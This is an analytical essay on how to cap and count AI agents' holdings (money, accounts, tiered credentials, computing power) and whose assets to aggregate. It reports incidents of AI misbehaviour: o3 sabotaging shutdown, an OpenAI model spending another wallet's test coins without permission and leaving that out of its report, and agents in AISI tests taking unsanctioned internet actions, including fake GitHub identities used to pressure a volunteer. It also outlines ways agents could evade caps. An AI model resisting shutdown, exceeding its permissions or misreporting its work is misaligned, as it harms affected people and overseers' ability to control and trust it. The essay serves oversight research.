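The oldest of the three caps limited how much capital, and in some cases how much land, a business corporation could hold. It survives mainly in a court opinion about chain stores. In the 1920s and 1930s, states tried to protect independent retailers from national chains, often with a tax that rose with the number of stores in the chain. The Supreme Court struck down Florida's version by six votes to three in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933). In the best-known dissent, reprinted in ILSR's *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (2016), Brandeis recounted how states had once routinely imposed such caps, to show that a state could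 restrain the size of corporations if it wished.

Capital in this sense was the total face value of the shares that a company's charter allowed it to issue. The figure was exact because it was printed in a document that the state had approved, but it measured only what the owners put in. A company with a capital limit of 100,000 dollars that earned 10 percent a year and kept all its profits would have about 259,000 dollars of its own after ten years, without issuing one extra share. A limit on land was closer to a true outcome limit, since it also counted acres bought with profits, and land was easy to trace through deeds.

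A company that wanted more capital had to ask the state for permission, so no quarterly test was needed. There was also little need for a schedule of fines, because a corporation existed only by virtue of its charter and a state could go to court to revoke it. The caps applied to each corporation separately and did not count together the several corporations that one group of investors might own.

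In Brandeis's account, states abandoned the caps because companies could incorporate elsewhere, not because the caps had proved impossible to measure. Some smaller states wanted the fees and offered charters with few restrictions, which let a corporation do business across the country. The large industrial states could keep their limits and lose the companies, or drop the limits and keep some revenue and control, and they chose to drop them. Brandeis described this competition as a race of "laxity". His account supported his side of the case, and it plays down another possible reason, that railways and steel mills needed more capital than the old limits allowed.

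Modern US position limits make it harder for traders to avoid them by moving to foreign exchanges. The limits cover contracts on those exchanges that settle against a US price and that traders in the United States can trade directly. A cap on AI agents would still be open to this kind of avoidance, because a deployer can rent a model, a server and a payment account in three different countries in an afternoon.

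The Florida law also had a sensible rule about which goods to count. Besides the licence fee, it charged 3 dollars for every 1,000 dollars of goods in each store. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, this included goods the owner kept in storage to sell through the store, so a retailer could not reduce the charge by moving stock to a warehouse.

### What AI agents lack

Both modern caps use records that existed before the cap did. Wells Fargo was already filing FR Y-9C, and a futures exchange cannot run without a list of who holds which contracts. Nobody files a balance sheet for an AI agent, and no company has a list of the online shop's 12 accounts. Agents often leave a more detailed log than any human trader would, but the log records actions, so somebody still has to work out what the agent holds now, including anything it obtained outside the logged system.

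Money has a built-in unit of measurement, but other holdings don't. Counting logins, for example, gives a newsletter subscription the same weight as an administrator's password.

The timing rules in existing law are harder to apply to agents. Wells Fargo's assets changed slowly enough for a six-month average to describe them. The shop's money grows so fast that its average balance over the month, about 1,298 dollars, is less than half of the final 3,096, so a ceiling of 2,000 dollars on the monthly average would never restrict it. At Hugging Face, the agents' access grew within hours. The intraday rule for futures is a better model, but it relies on an exchange that sees every trade as it happens, and there is no equivalent for agents.

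A shop agent might hold 1,400 dollars under a ceiling of 1,000 because 600 of it is customers' deposits that it will refund next week. An exemption like the one for hedging would be reasonable here, and the refund records would support it, just as records of stored wheat support a hedge. A simpler method, suggested by the 2020 loan exclusion, would be to keep the exempt money in a separate, labelled account from the start.

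The largest difference between these cases and AI agents is the legal status of the holder. Wells Fargo is a registered company that signed its own order, and every futures account has a named owner who can pay a fine. An agent like Luna owns nothing on paper, so there would be no holdings to add up under a test based on 10 percent ownership. But the futures rules also cover anyone who controls an account without owning it, and their provision on identical trading strategies, which would matter for copies of one agent, does not depend on ownership either.

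## Deciding whose holdings count as the agent's

A cap on an agent's holdings needs a rule for which assets to add up. The rule can't start from a named owner, because an AI agent formally owns nothing. It is also often unclear where one agent ends and another begins.

### Where one agent ends and another begins

Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, describe an agent as a script that runs in a loop and calls a language model. The same script can call several models, different scripts can call the same model, and each call can include different memories and context.

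Suppose the owner of the online shop reviews last month. The script used a cheap model for routine emails and an expensive one for pricing decisions. Before a busy weekend, it started six copies of itself to answer customers. The copies shared the same instructions, but their conversation histories soon differed. The script also started three sub-agents (agents that another agent sets to work on part of its task) to look for suppliers, and these stopped running when they finished. In the third week, the developer of the expensive model replaced it with a new version. The owner would probably say that one agent ran the shop, while an engineer might count ten.

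Arbel and colleagues compare gradual changes to an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces every plank during the voyage. They also point out that some agents exist only briefly. In their story about a household internet connection, the cheap agents that probed the router stop running months before the FBI arrives. An inspector also can't tell whether two copies are the same agent by watching them, since they may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

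The rule "No agent may hold more than 1,000 dollars" sets an exact limit but doesn't define "agent". Two assessors could therefore agree about every account and still disagree about whether anyone has broken the rule.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think the law will need two kinds of identity for AI systems. Thin identity links an AI's actions to a responsible human, and thick identity divides AI systems into separate, lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals. Thin identity isn't enough, they argue, because even a careful owner can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does. When a shop employee commits a murder, the law can punish the employee as well as ask whether the employer was at fault. They want a similar option for AI agents, such as confiscating an agent's assets, which works only if the penalty is applied to the right agent.

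The example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, shows why it is hard to decide whose holdings count as an agent's. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna can confess to everything and give her money to Betty before a court seizes it. A court has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, so it has to know what they want.

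There is a little evidence that this matters for AI. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added to the prompt that the computer held the only copy of the model, the models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. This is weak support for a legal category, since the effect was fairly small and came from a change in the prompt.

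A cap on holdings can work without thick identity if a deployer is responsible for any breach. Enforcing the cap then requires thin identity, to find the deployer, and a rule for grouping agents that an inspector can apply without knowing the agents' goals.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid counting agents by creating a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners, who would normally lose no more than their stake if the company failed.

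The owner would give an AI manager a private key, which is a secret code for signing instructions. Anyone with the matching public key, which the register would publish, could check a signature within milliseconds. The manager could then issue limited credentials to other AIs. One copy might be allowed to read the network settings but not change them, and another to approve purchases of up to 100 dollars. The law would treat every properly signed action as the corporation's own, however many AIs were involved, and the signatures could be traced back to the human owner.

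Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. The corporation would hold the money and computing power that its AIs need, so a manager that gave broad authority to an AI with different goals could lose everything. Managers would therefore share control carefully, and corporations that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. This prediction rests on an analogy with ordinary firms, because the register and laws it depends on don't exist yet. Even if the prediction is right, a badly run corporation could hold a great deal before it failed.

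A-corps are attractive for an outcome limit because an inspector could compare one company's books with the cap. Arbel and colleagues don't propose a cap, but they mention that voters could tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthiness. They also doubt that enough people would adopt A-corps voluntarily. They say the law should eventually require agents that act in public to register, and businesses to check agents' credentials.

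### The holder and the decider

Cowen and Pearson object that the entity holding the assets may not be what makes the decisions, which they call the incidence problem. At any moment, the decision-maker is some combination of a model, a script and the current context. If a court empties the corporation's account, whatever made the decision may carry on elsewhere. An agent could leave its credentials unused so that an action can't be traced to it. It could also work through many corporations, so that a penalty on one has little effect, or leak its key, so that a signature no longer identifies anyone.

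Their main concern is "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a responsible person or institution. The creator may have died, set the agent free on purpose, or hidden behind a shell company. An A-corp needs a human owner on record, which an untethered agent doesn't have.

Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to discourage agents from creating endless corporations. They add that splitting up would hamper an organisation's work, and that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. Cowen and Pearson doubt that splitting up would hamper an untethered agent, which may have no internal operations to disrupt. Their doubt seems justified for ordinary agents too, at least for holdings, because software can manage 25 accounts almost as easily as one.

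The incidence problem is less serious for a cap than for a punishment. An inspector can add up assets without knowing which model chose to acquire them, and a deployer can pay the fine. But a cap on only the corporation's holdings would not cover assets held outside it, so the cap needs a broader rule for what counts.

### Three counting rules

A legal ownership rule counts what the agent owns on paper, which today is nothing. A bill that a Missouri Senate committee heard in March 2026 would keep it that way by declaring that AI cannot own property, and would make the owner or user responsible for any harm the AI causes, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) lists several other states that have passed or considered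 measures against legal personhood for AI.

If agents can't own property, the shop's 3,096 dollars belong to the shop's owner, and a cap on what the agent owns will never restrict it. Counting everything the owner has would be no better, because it would mix the shop's money with the owner's savings and house.

Ownership is also uncertain when agents create other agents. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, discusses Cowen's suggestion that nobody owns an agent that another agent started without human instruction. Fagan would apply ordinary property law instead. A traceable agent and whatever it produces would belong to its originator, while an untraceable one would generally belong to whoever first took control of it. These rules might help a tax office, but they would still assign the assets to a person and leave the agent's own holdings at zero.

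New law could change this. WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'* describes a Delaware proposal for AI-run companies that could own assets. But Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting personhood to advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. A counting rule based on ownership could not be settled until that dispute is resolved, and it would still leave out whatever the agent kept outside its company.

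A control test counts an asset as the agent's if the agent can use or dispose of it, whoever legally owns it. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a rented machine that belonged to another company's customer. A control test would count that machine, which an ownership rule would leave out.

Like futures regulation, some commercial law already relies on control. Under Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for US states, a person controls a digital asset if, roughly, they can benefit from it, prevent others from doing so, and transfer these powers.

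A cap needs a looser test than exclusive control, because agents rarely have it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with its own digital wallet still depends on an operator who can shut down its servers. Property law has to settle who is entitled to the asset, but for a cap it is enough that the agent could spend the money today, even if the owner could also take it back.

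The test should also cover indirect access. If the shop agent registered its 12 accounts with one email address, anyone who controls that address can probably take over all 12 by resetting their passwords. An inspector who asked only which passwords the agent had stored could miss some of the accounts it controls.

**Attribution to the deployer** adds together what all of a deployer's agents control, including copies and sub-agents, and makes the deployer answer for the total. Courts and tribunals already tend to hold the organisation responsible rather than its software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.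 The complaint covers several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face.

This rule's weakness is that somebody has to find the deployer. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have staff using agents without approval, so a company may not know about all of its own agents. Untethered agents have no deployer. Cowen and Pearson would pressure the businesses such agents need, for example by requiring sellers of computing power to check an agent's registration. They accept that agents with their own hardware or stolen credentials could get round this. Broughel, in *operation chokepoint for ai agents*, replies that rules requiring banks to identify their customers have the same gap, and that nobody abandons those rules because some people use shell companies. His comparison supports having a rule, but it gives no reason to expect the rule to catch the agents trying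 hardest to avoid it.

### Twenty-five sub-agents

Suppose a cap says that no agent may hold more than 1,000 dollars. The shop agent starts 25 sub-agents, opens an account for each in the owner's name, and puts 900 dollars in each account. It can tell any sub-agent to send the money back. The total is

25 × 900 = 22,500 dollars.

The same owner also has an unrelated agent that manages bookings for a holiday flat and controls 600 dollars.

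| Counting rule | Amount compared with the cap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | 0 dollars for each agent | No breach |
| Control, each sub-agent separately | 900 dollars, 25 times | No breach |
| Control, including what the shop agent can direct | 22,500 dollars | Breach, at 22.5 times the cap |
| Attribution to the deployer | 23,100 dollars | Breach, at 23.1 times the cap |

The control test counts sub-agents' holdings as the agent's only if it includes assets that the agent controls through others. Otherwise, the cap limits each account but not the total, so an agent could control a million dollars through 1,112 sub-agents holding 900 dollars or less each.

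Claudio Zucca, an economist at the European Investment Bank, sees a similar weakness in proposals to give AI systems legal personhood. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), owners could create AI entities at almost no cost and split their activity among many of them, so capital requirements for each entity would become ineffective.

### Which agents to add together

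Aggregation needs a test for which agents are connected, and the most obvious one is descent. An agent, its copies and its sub-agents would count as one family, which could often be identified from a log of which agent started which. This test would group the 25 sub-agents together. It would have helped little at Hugging Face, where OpenAI launched the agents itself and they found one another through a message board. Most of the 700 or so agents that joined the attack would have counted as separate families, even though they were sharing credentials.

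Grouping holdings by model would be too broad. Two strangers whose shops both run on Claude have no connection that would justify a shared cap. An agent could also leave the group by switching models.

Grouping by deployer covers both the sub-agents and the Hugging Face agents, and needs no judgement about goals or cooperation. Blycha and colleagues take a similar approach. They define an AI agent to include its copies, the agents it creates and a system of several agents acting together, and would register AI systems as legal objects tied to one or more identified legal persons.

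Adding up the holdings of all a deployer's agents causes problems for large organisations. A company with 10,000 agents that control 900 dollars each would have a total of 9 million dollars, even if the agents did unrelated jobs and could not touch one another's money. A cap that was sensible for a hobbyist would be far too low for that company. One answer is to combine agents' holdings only if the agents work on the same task, or if one can direct another or use its assets. Access rights are fairly easy to check, but people can disagree about what counts as the same task, and a deployer would have a reason to describe one task as several.

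An owner could also set up 25 companies with one agent each, so that each deployer would report 900 dollars. To catch this, the rule has to attribute the companies' holdings to the people behind them, as futures law does with its 10 percent ownership test and its rule on people who trade under an agreement.

### Shared wallets

Suppose five agents can each spend from one wallet that contains 3,000 dollars. Each of them controls the full 3,000, since any one could empty it. Adding the five figures gives 15,000 dollars, which is five times the money that exists. Dividing the wallet gives 600 dollars each, which understates what any one agent could do. The sensible total for a group is

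holdings of the group = value of everything its members, acting together, can use or dispose of, with each asset counted once.

This gives 3,000 dollars. The words "acting together" matter when a wallet requires two signatures. If three agents have one signing key each, none of them controls the money alone, but any two can spend all of it, so the group's total is again 3,000 dollars.

If a wallet requires two keys and a human holds one of them, the agents can only propose payments, and the money shouldn't count as theirs. It is easy to check whether the wallet's software requires the human's signature, but much harder to check whether the human reads the requests before signing them, and a rule that depended on that would lead to disputes.

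*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends giving agents limited authority over a wallet, because in the standard design anyone with the private key has complete control. It suggests measures such as spending caps, time limits, lists of approved recipients and human approval above a certain amount. Such limits can reduce how much of the wallet counts as the agent's, depending on how they are set. If the owner must approve any payment above 200 dollars, the agent can still empty a 3,000-dollar wallet with 15 payments of 200 dollars. If the wallet releases only 200 dollars in total until the owner renews the allowance, the agent controls only 200 dollars.

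### Assets the deployer already owned

An owner may give the shop agent the login to a bank account that already contains 40,000 dollars of savings. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes this as an account holder choosing to exercise her existing rights through software. The savings still legally belong to the owner, but a control test counts them as the agent's holdings even before the agent has sold anything.

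One solution is to list the owner's assets at the start and subtract them. After 30 days the agent would control the savings and the shop's 3,096 dollars, or 43,096 dollars in all. Subtracting the savings and the original 500-dollar stake leaves 2,596 dollars, which is the shop's profit. This measures what the agent has gained, but not what it could do with the savings. The agent could spend all 40,000 dollars on rented computers, and if those counted at cost, the net figure would not change.

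It seems better to count everything the agent can spend and let the owner keep other money out of the agent's reach. The shop's owner could comply in a few minutes by opening a separate account. An agent that manages a family's finances would need a higher cap, because its job requires access to the savings.

### Assets held by a person for the agent

Cowen and Pearson point out that an agent could pay a person to open an account on its behalf. Suppose the shop agent pays a freelancer 50 dollars a month to hold 5,000 dollars for it in her bank account and make payments when told to. The bank's records show only the freelancer, and under an ownership rule the money is hers. The answer is less clear under a control test, because she could refuse an instruction or keep the money.

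A workable rule would presume that the agent controls the money if the agent supplied it and the person has been paying it out on the agent's instructions. The deployer or the freelancer could offer evidence that the freelancer made her own decisions. The presumption would not cover wages, such as those of Luna's two employees, whom nobody tells how to spend their pay.

If the deployer has kept the agent's messages, such arrangements may be easier to prove than they would be between two people. If the agent used an outside messaging account, an inspector might see only a monthly payment of $50 and a transfer of $5,000 to somebody who looks like a supplier.

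## Counting money, accounts, credentials and computing power

An inspector who knows whose holdings to add up must then measure them. Money, accounts, credentials and computing power differ in how easy they are to measure.

| Holding | Unit | Record that proves it | Valuation rule | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars | Statements from banks and payment processors, public blockchains | Face value; goods at cost; coins at a published price | Money in accounts that nobody has listed |
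| Accounts | One account the agent can log in to now | The outside service's own register, sign-up emails | A plain count | Accounts are cheap to open and abandon |
| Credentials | One password, key or token that still works | The issuer's list of what it permits | A tier for each level of permission | Copying one leaves no trace |
| Computing power | Operations per second held, GPU-hours used | Invoices and usage logs | The price of renting the same capacity | Taken capacity shows up only in the victim's records |

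### Three ways to measure money

A limit on money could apply to the balance at a date, to the highest balance so far, or to the net gain. Net gain leaves out the owner's own contributions:

net gain = value held now + money the owner took out − money the owner put in

In the shop example, suppose each round's takings arrive all at once and the agent restocks immediately. On day 31, with no goods left, it pays a supplier 2,500 dollars in advance.

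| Moment | Balance | Highest balance so far | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 28, with a full storeroom | 0 | 2,580 | 2,080, with goods at cost |
| Day 30, with everything sold | 3,096 | 3,096 | 2,596 |
| Day 31, after the advance payment | 596 | 3,096 | 2,596 if the payment counts as an asset, 96 if not |

The account balance on a given date is the simplest figure to check, but it falls when the agent restocks. Adding unsold goods at cost corrects for this, and no valuer is needed because the invoices show the cost.

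An agent can't hide its highest balance with a well-timed purchase. This balance has to be the highest total across all accounts at any single moment, not the sum of each account's peak. If the agent passes the same 900 dollars through four accounts, the peaks add up to 3,600 dollars, though the agent never held more than 900. An inspector therefore needs the time of each transaction, because daily closing balances would miss money that came and went within the day. Using the highest balance can also be unfair. If a customer pays 5,000 dollars by mistake and gets it back an hour later, the peak stays on the agent's record unless the rule excludes refunds.

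A ceiling on net gain works poorly even when the agent can't reach the owner's savings, although net gain is usually what an owner wants to know. An agent that borrows 10,000 dollars shows no net gain, and neither does one that earns 5,000 dollars and spends it all on advertising.

None of the three measures includes unused credit. Andon Labs gave the agent Luna a credit card, so Luna could spend money that appeared in no balance. A control test should count the unused part of a credit limit, which the card issuer can confirm. It should also convert foreign money and cryptocurrency at a published exchange rate for a fixed hour, so that neither side can pick the hour that suits it.

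### Coins without a market value

An incident that OpenAI disclosed on October 15, 2026 raises the question of whether worthless money counts. On June 26 an internal research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, then in training, had the task of updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The work included putting programs on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain. Doing so requires a fee in practice coins that have no value outside testing. According to the company's incident report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI "supplied no funded wallet" and gave no permission to spend from any wallet the model might find.

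The model tried to get free practice coins and failed. It then checked 362 addresses whose recovery phrases, the strings of words that unlock a wallet, were already public among developers. One address held enough coins, and the model paid the fee from it. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, the model considered the ethics of this in its recorded reasoning, then dismissed the concern on the grounds that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and the coins valueless.

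These coins have no market value, so a dollar ceiling would never catch them. It is better to enter them at zero under money and to enter the wallet's key under credentials. The problem was that the model used somebody else's wallet without permission, and this would have been the same problem if the coins had been worth a million dollars. There is an argument for counting the coins as money, since the model needed them to finish and could finish once it had them. But assessors would have no published price to help them agree on a figure, and a rule that counted worthless units would also have to count points in a video game. If the coins later acquire a published price, they can be counted under money from that day.

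The 362 addresses are a problem for the control test. If control means being able to spend, the model controlled every funded wallet among them, and so did anyone else who knew the phrases. Counting these wallets would add the same coins to the holdings of every agent that can look up a public phrase. It would be more sensible to count a wallet whose phrase is public only after the agent has spent from it.

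The case also shows that an agent's own report is weak evidence. The model reported that the task was complete and left out where the coins had come from. OpenAI found out 91 days later, on September 25, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026). Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the company discovered the incident after expanding its monitoring that month. The payment had been public on the blockchain all along, but the blockchain identifies parties only by address, and only OpenAI's logs could connect this address to a model. The published report redacts the amount, the wallet address and the recovery phrase, and nobody has identified the owner, so an outsider can't check the sum. A regulator would need the unredacted log to do so.

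### Accounts that agents open for themselves

In late July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, much as OpenAI had done for its ExploitGym test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

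According to OpenAI (2026), Sol reused an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub that another developer's agent had left in public. It also registered accounts with outside providers of DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses, and of tunnelling, which makes a machine on a private network reachable from the internet. Sol was looking for a way into the simulated network, and AISI judged that the task did not require any of this. AISI thinks the lack of explicit instructions on how the agents could use the internet may have contributed.

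OpenAI does not give the number of accounts. Noqta's *UK AI Security Institute* (2026), a news report on AISI's findings, gives the number of services as six. The exact number of accounts hardly matters for judging the model's behaviour, but it would determine whether the model had breached a cap of five accounts.

Limits should count accounts rather than services. In AISI's most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 created several false identities on GitHub and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code. A count of services would have included only GitHub. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

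AISI could reconstruct all this because it had a full transcript of every run. After its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, staff went through all 122 transcripts with software and by hand. A shop owner is unlikely to have such complete records. The best evidence may be the agent's inbox, since most services send new customers a welcome message. Each service also keeps a customer register that a regulator could demand.

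Accounts also outlast the runs that open them. One agent in AISI's exercise left public instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. An inspector should count each of these accounts once, as with a shared wallet.

### Credentials, in tiers

A credential is anything that makes a service accept a request as authorised, such as a password, key or token. An account may have several credentials, some of which may also open other accounts.

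A plain cap of 20 credentials would forbid an agent to hold 21 newsletter logins but allow it to hold an administrator's key to a hospital network. A plain count also includes credentials that no longer work. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a server where Google's security researchers found more than 23,800 stolen secrets, with a dashboard for checking which were still valid. An inspector can't check this way, because trying a stolen password means entering somebody's account. The issuer has to confirm which credentials still work.

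Sorting credentials by what they permit deals with the hospital key:

| Tier | What the credential permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Receiving or viewing information | A newsletter login |
| 2. Act | Posting, messaging or ordering in the account's own name, with separate payment each time | A marketplace login |
| 3. Commit | Moving money, running up debts or changing someone else's data | A key to a payment processor |
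| 4. Control | Running code on a machine, opening a system to outsiders, or issuing and resetting other credentials | An administrator's key |

A credential belongs in the highest tier that any of its permissions reaches, including permissions it gives indirectly. For example, the login to an email account that can reset a payment password belongs in tier 4. Sol's accounts with tunnelling providers would also go in tier 4, since they could open a closed machine to the internet. OpenAI's description isn't enough to place the GitHub token, because its tier depends on permissions that only GitHub's records would show.

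In a separate test by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI systems, an OpenAI model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. The test environment should have had no internet access, but Irregular had misconfigured it. The model found credentials and used them to operate the site. A plain count would show only one or a few new credentials, but they would belong in tier 4 if they allowed the model to run the site's server.

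Services describe permissions differently, so two assessors might disagree about which tier a key belongs in. A regulator could publish a list that assigns the common permissions of large services to tiers, much as the CFTC publishes its position limits in an appendix. Assessors would still have to judge the permissions of less common services themselves.

A separate cap for each tier avoids having to weigh one tier against another. If the tiers were combined into one score, for example by giving each tier ten times the weight of the one below, a thousand newsletter logins would count the same as one administrator's key, and nothing justifies that. A rule might allow any number of tier 1 credentials, twenty in tier 2, five in tier 3 and none in tier 4 without the deployer's written approval.

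The main weakness of counting credentials is that an agent can copy them. It can put a password in its notes, send it to another agent or post it on a message board, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that the others are gone. An inspector can prove that the issuer has cancelled a credential, but not that the agent no longer has it, so the count should go down only when the issuer cancels or changes the credential.

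### Computing power, rented and taken

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most of the computing for AI. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so ten GPUs running for a day come to 240 GPU-hours. This is a flow, like spending. The corresponding stock is capacity, which engineers measure in operations per second, meaning how many calculations the hardware can do each second. The two are related by

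operations done = operations per second × seconds × share of capacity used.

GPU-hours on different chips are not comparable. A chip rated at 100 trillion operations per second needs 240 hours for work that a chip ten times as fast does in 24. A limit in GPU-hours would therefore reward an agent for choosing faster chips. A limit in operations per second avoids this if it also specifies the numerical precision, since the same chip does more operations per second at lower precision. The manufacturer's rating is a better basis than measured speed because two assessors can read it off the same data sheet.

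An agent that uses a language model over the internet may not know what chips the model runs on, but it gets a bill for tokens. Tokens from a small model and a large one need very different amounts of computing, so money is the only common measure.

Computing power should count toward the cap at its market rental price. An invoice shows the amount for rented capacity, but an agent that takes capacity without permission pays nothing, so counting only what it paid would make theft the easiest way to stay under the cap. If 100 GPUs rent for 2 dollars an hour each, using them for ten hours counts as 2,000 dollars, whether or not the agent paid.

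In a report on October 21, 2026, the security company Symantec described an attack agent built to take capacity. During the summer, a decoy that Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service received the agent's full instructions (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). The agent does its planning on other people's AI services, which uses up the owners' processing time or adds to their per-token fees. Its instructions allow it up to 100,000 actions without human approval and list databases, credentials and machines for producing cryptocurrency among the things to collect. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec saw a design "meant to sustain itself, with each compromise capable of funding the next".

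This is much stronger evidence of what somebody built than of what the agent obtained, because the decoy did not run any of the agent's tools and Symantec's report doesn't give the number of successful compromises. The agent also differs from Sol and the model with the practice coins because its operators told it to take things.

How much computing the agent could use within the limit of 100,000 actions depends on the number of tokens in each step. At 2,000 tokens a step and 2 dollars per million tokens, the whole run would cost the victims 400 dollars. At 20,000 tokens a step, it would cost them 4,000 dollars. The operators' own accounts might show no spending in either case, so a budget would not restrain the agent. The operators are also hard to find, because working through a stranger's service keeps them anonymous (Help Net Security, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks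 at victims’ expense*, 2026).

An outsider with good access can estimate the value of the computing that an agent has used. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a hacker's agents try to break into more than 1,200 websites in September and October 2026 and succeed at more than 100. The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100* gives his estimate that the agents used roughly 5,000 dollars' worth of tokens. An estimate this rough would be enough to show a breach of a 500-dollar cap but not of a 4,900-dollar one.

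Outsiders can gain the use of resources without breaking in. In *Beyond Direct Access*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could get an agent to use its owner's resources for the outsider's purposes. For example, an agent might refuse to reveal the key to a GPU server but still run the outsider's training job on that server. Across 900 prompts in simulated environments, such requests succeeded between 70.0 and 89.6 percent of the time, depending on the model. Requests to hand over the resource itself succeeded 62.4 to 84.0 percentage points less often.

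The rates come from prompts written to cause this failure, so they don't show how often it happens in practice. It is still a serious problem for a ledger, because the usage log accurately shows that the owner's agent used the GPU but doesn't identify who benefited. The requesting agent holds no key or machine. To count this capacity as the requesting agent's, the ledger would need the messages between the two agents, and the control test would have to check whether the requesting agent could get the work done again whenever it liked.

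### The shop's ledger

At the end of day 30, the shop agent might hold the following. The account and machine details are invented for the example.

| Line | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 3,096 dollars, also the highest balance so far; net gain 2,596 | Payment processor's statement |
| Unsold goods, at cost | 0 dollars | Supplier invoices, sales records |
| Unused credit | 400 dollars from one supplier | The supplier's written terms |
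| Accounts | 13, including the email account that the owner supplied | Welcome emails, the services' registers |
| Credentials | 15: two in tier 1, six in tier 2, four in tier 3, three in tier 4 | The issuers' permission lists |
| Rented computing power | One GPU rated at 100 trillion operations per second; 240 GPU-hours used since day 21 | Cloud provider's invoice |
| Taken computing power | None known | None |

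Tier 1 contains the two newsletters. Tier 2 contains the logins for the marketplace, the postage service and four suppliers. Tier 3 contains the password and a separate key for the payment processor, the login for an advertising platform that charges a stored card, and the login for a fifth supplier, which bills later. Tier 4 contains the password and the key for the cloud provider, which can start new machines, and the password for the email account. Practice coins like those in OpenAI's case would have added one key to tier 3 and nothing to the money line.

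At 40 cents an hour, the GPU costs 288 dollars for a 30-day month. This rent should not be added to the 3,096 dollars, because the shop would pay it out of that money. If the agent instead takes capacity that somebody else pays for, that capacity adds to what the agent can do.

The five tests give these results:

| Line | Exact definition | Visible in records | Leads to agent and deployer | Same figure twice | Hard to manipulate |
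|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Unsold goods, at cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Unused credit | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Accounts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Credentials, by tier | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Rented computing power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Taken computing power | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |

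Money does well because the shop's accounts are in the owner's name and the statements come from a company with no interest in the result. It scores only "partly" on manipulation because the agent could leave money with a freelancer or in a hidden account. A friendly supplier could also understate an invoice to lower the recorded value of the goods. Unused credit is harder to see, since a supplier may let a good customer pay late without writing it down.

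Accounts can be counted repeatably, since two people with the same list will both count 13, but the list itself may be unreliable. An agent near its cap could also run several activities through one account, or briefly borrow another agent's login, without raising its count. Credentials are harder to count consistently because sorting them into tiers takes judgement until somebody has classified the common permissions. A token found in a public file may not identify the person it was issued to, let alone the agent now using it.

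Rented and taken computing power are defined and valued in the same way and differ only in the records they leave. The cloud provider knows its customer and bills by the hour. The owner of an exposed service might notice a large bill but could not connect it to an online shop.

An entry of "none known" is much weaker than "none". An inspector could search the shop's inbox for welcome messages and find all 12 accounts the agent opened in a few minutes, if the agent used that address for all of them. The search would miss accounts opened with another address, though the inspector might find those in a log of the agent's outgoing connections if the owner had kept one.

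## Measuring how much an agent has changed the world

If the shop agent had deleted every customer record on day 29, its ledger for day 30 would have looked the same. A deletion need not change the money, accounts, credentials or computing power an agent holds. To limit what an agent changes, a regulator needs a way to measure change.

Alignment researchers have written several formulas for this, which they call impact measures. Each one scores how far an agent's actions have changed its environment. Most come from work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. The designer sets the reward to match a task, such as crossing a room, and may not think to mention the vase in the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, add a penalty for change:

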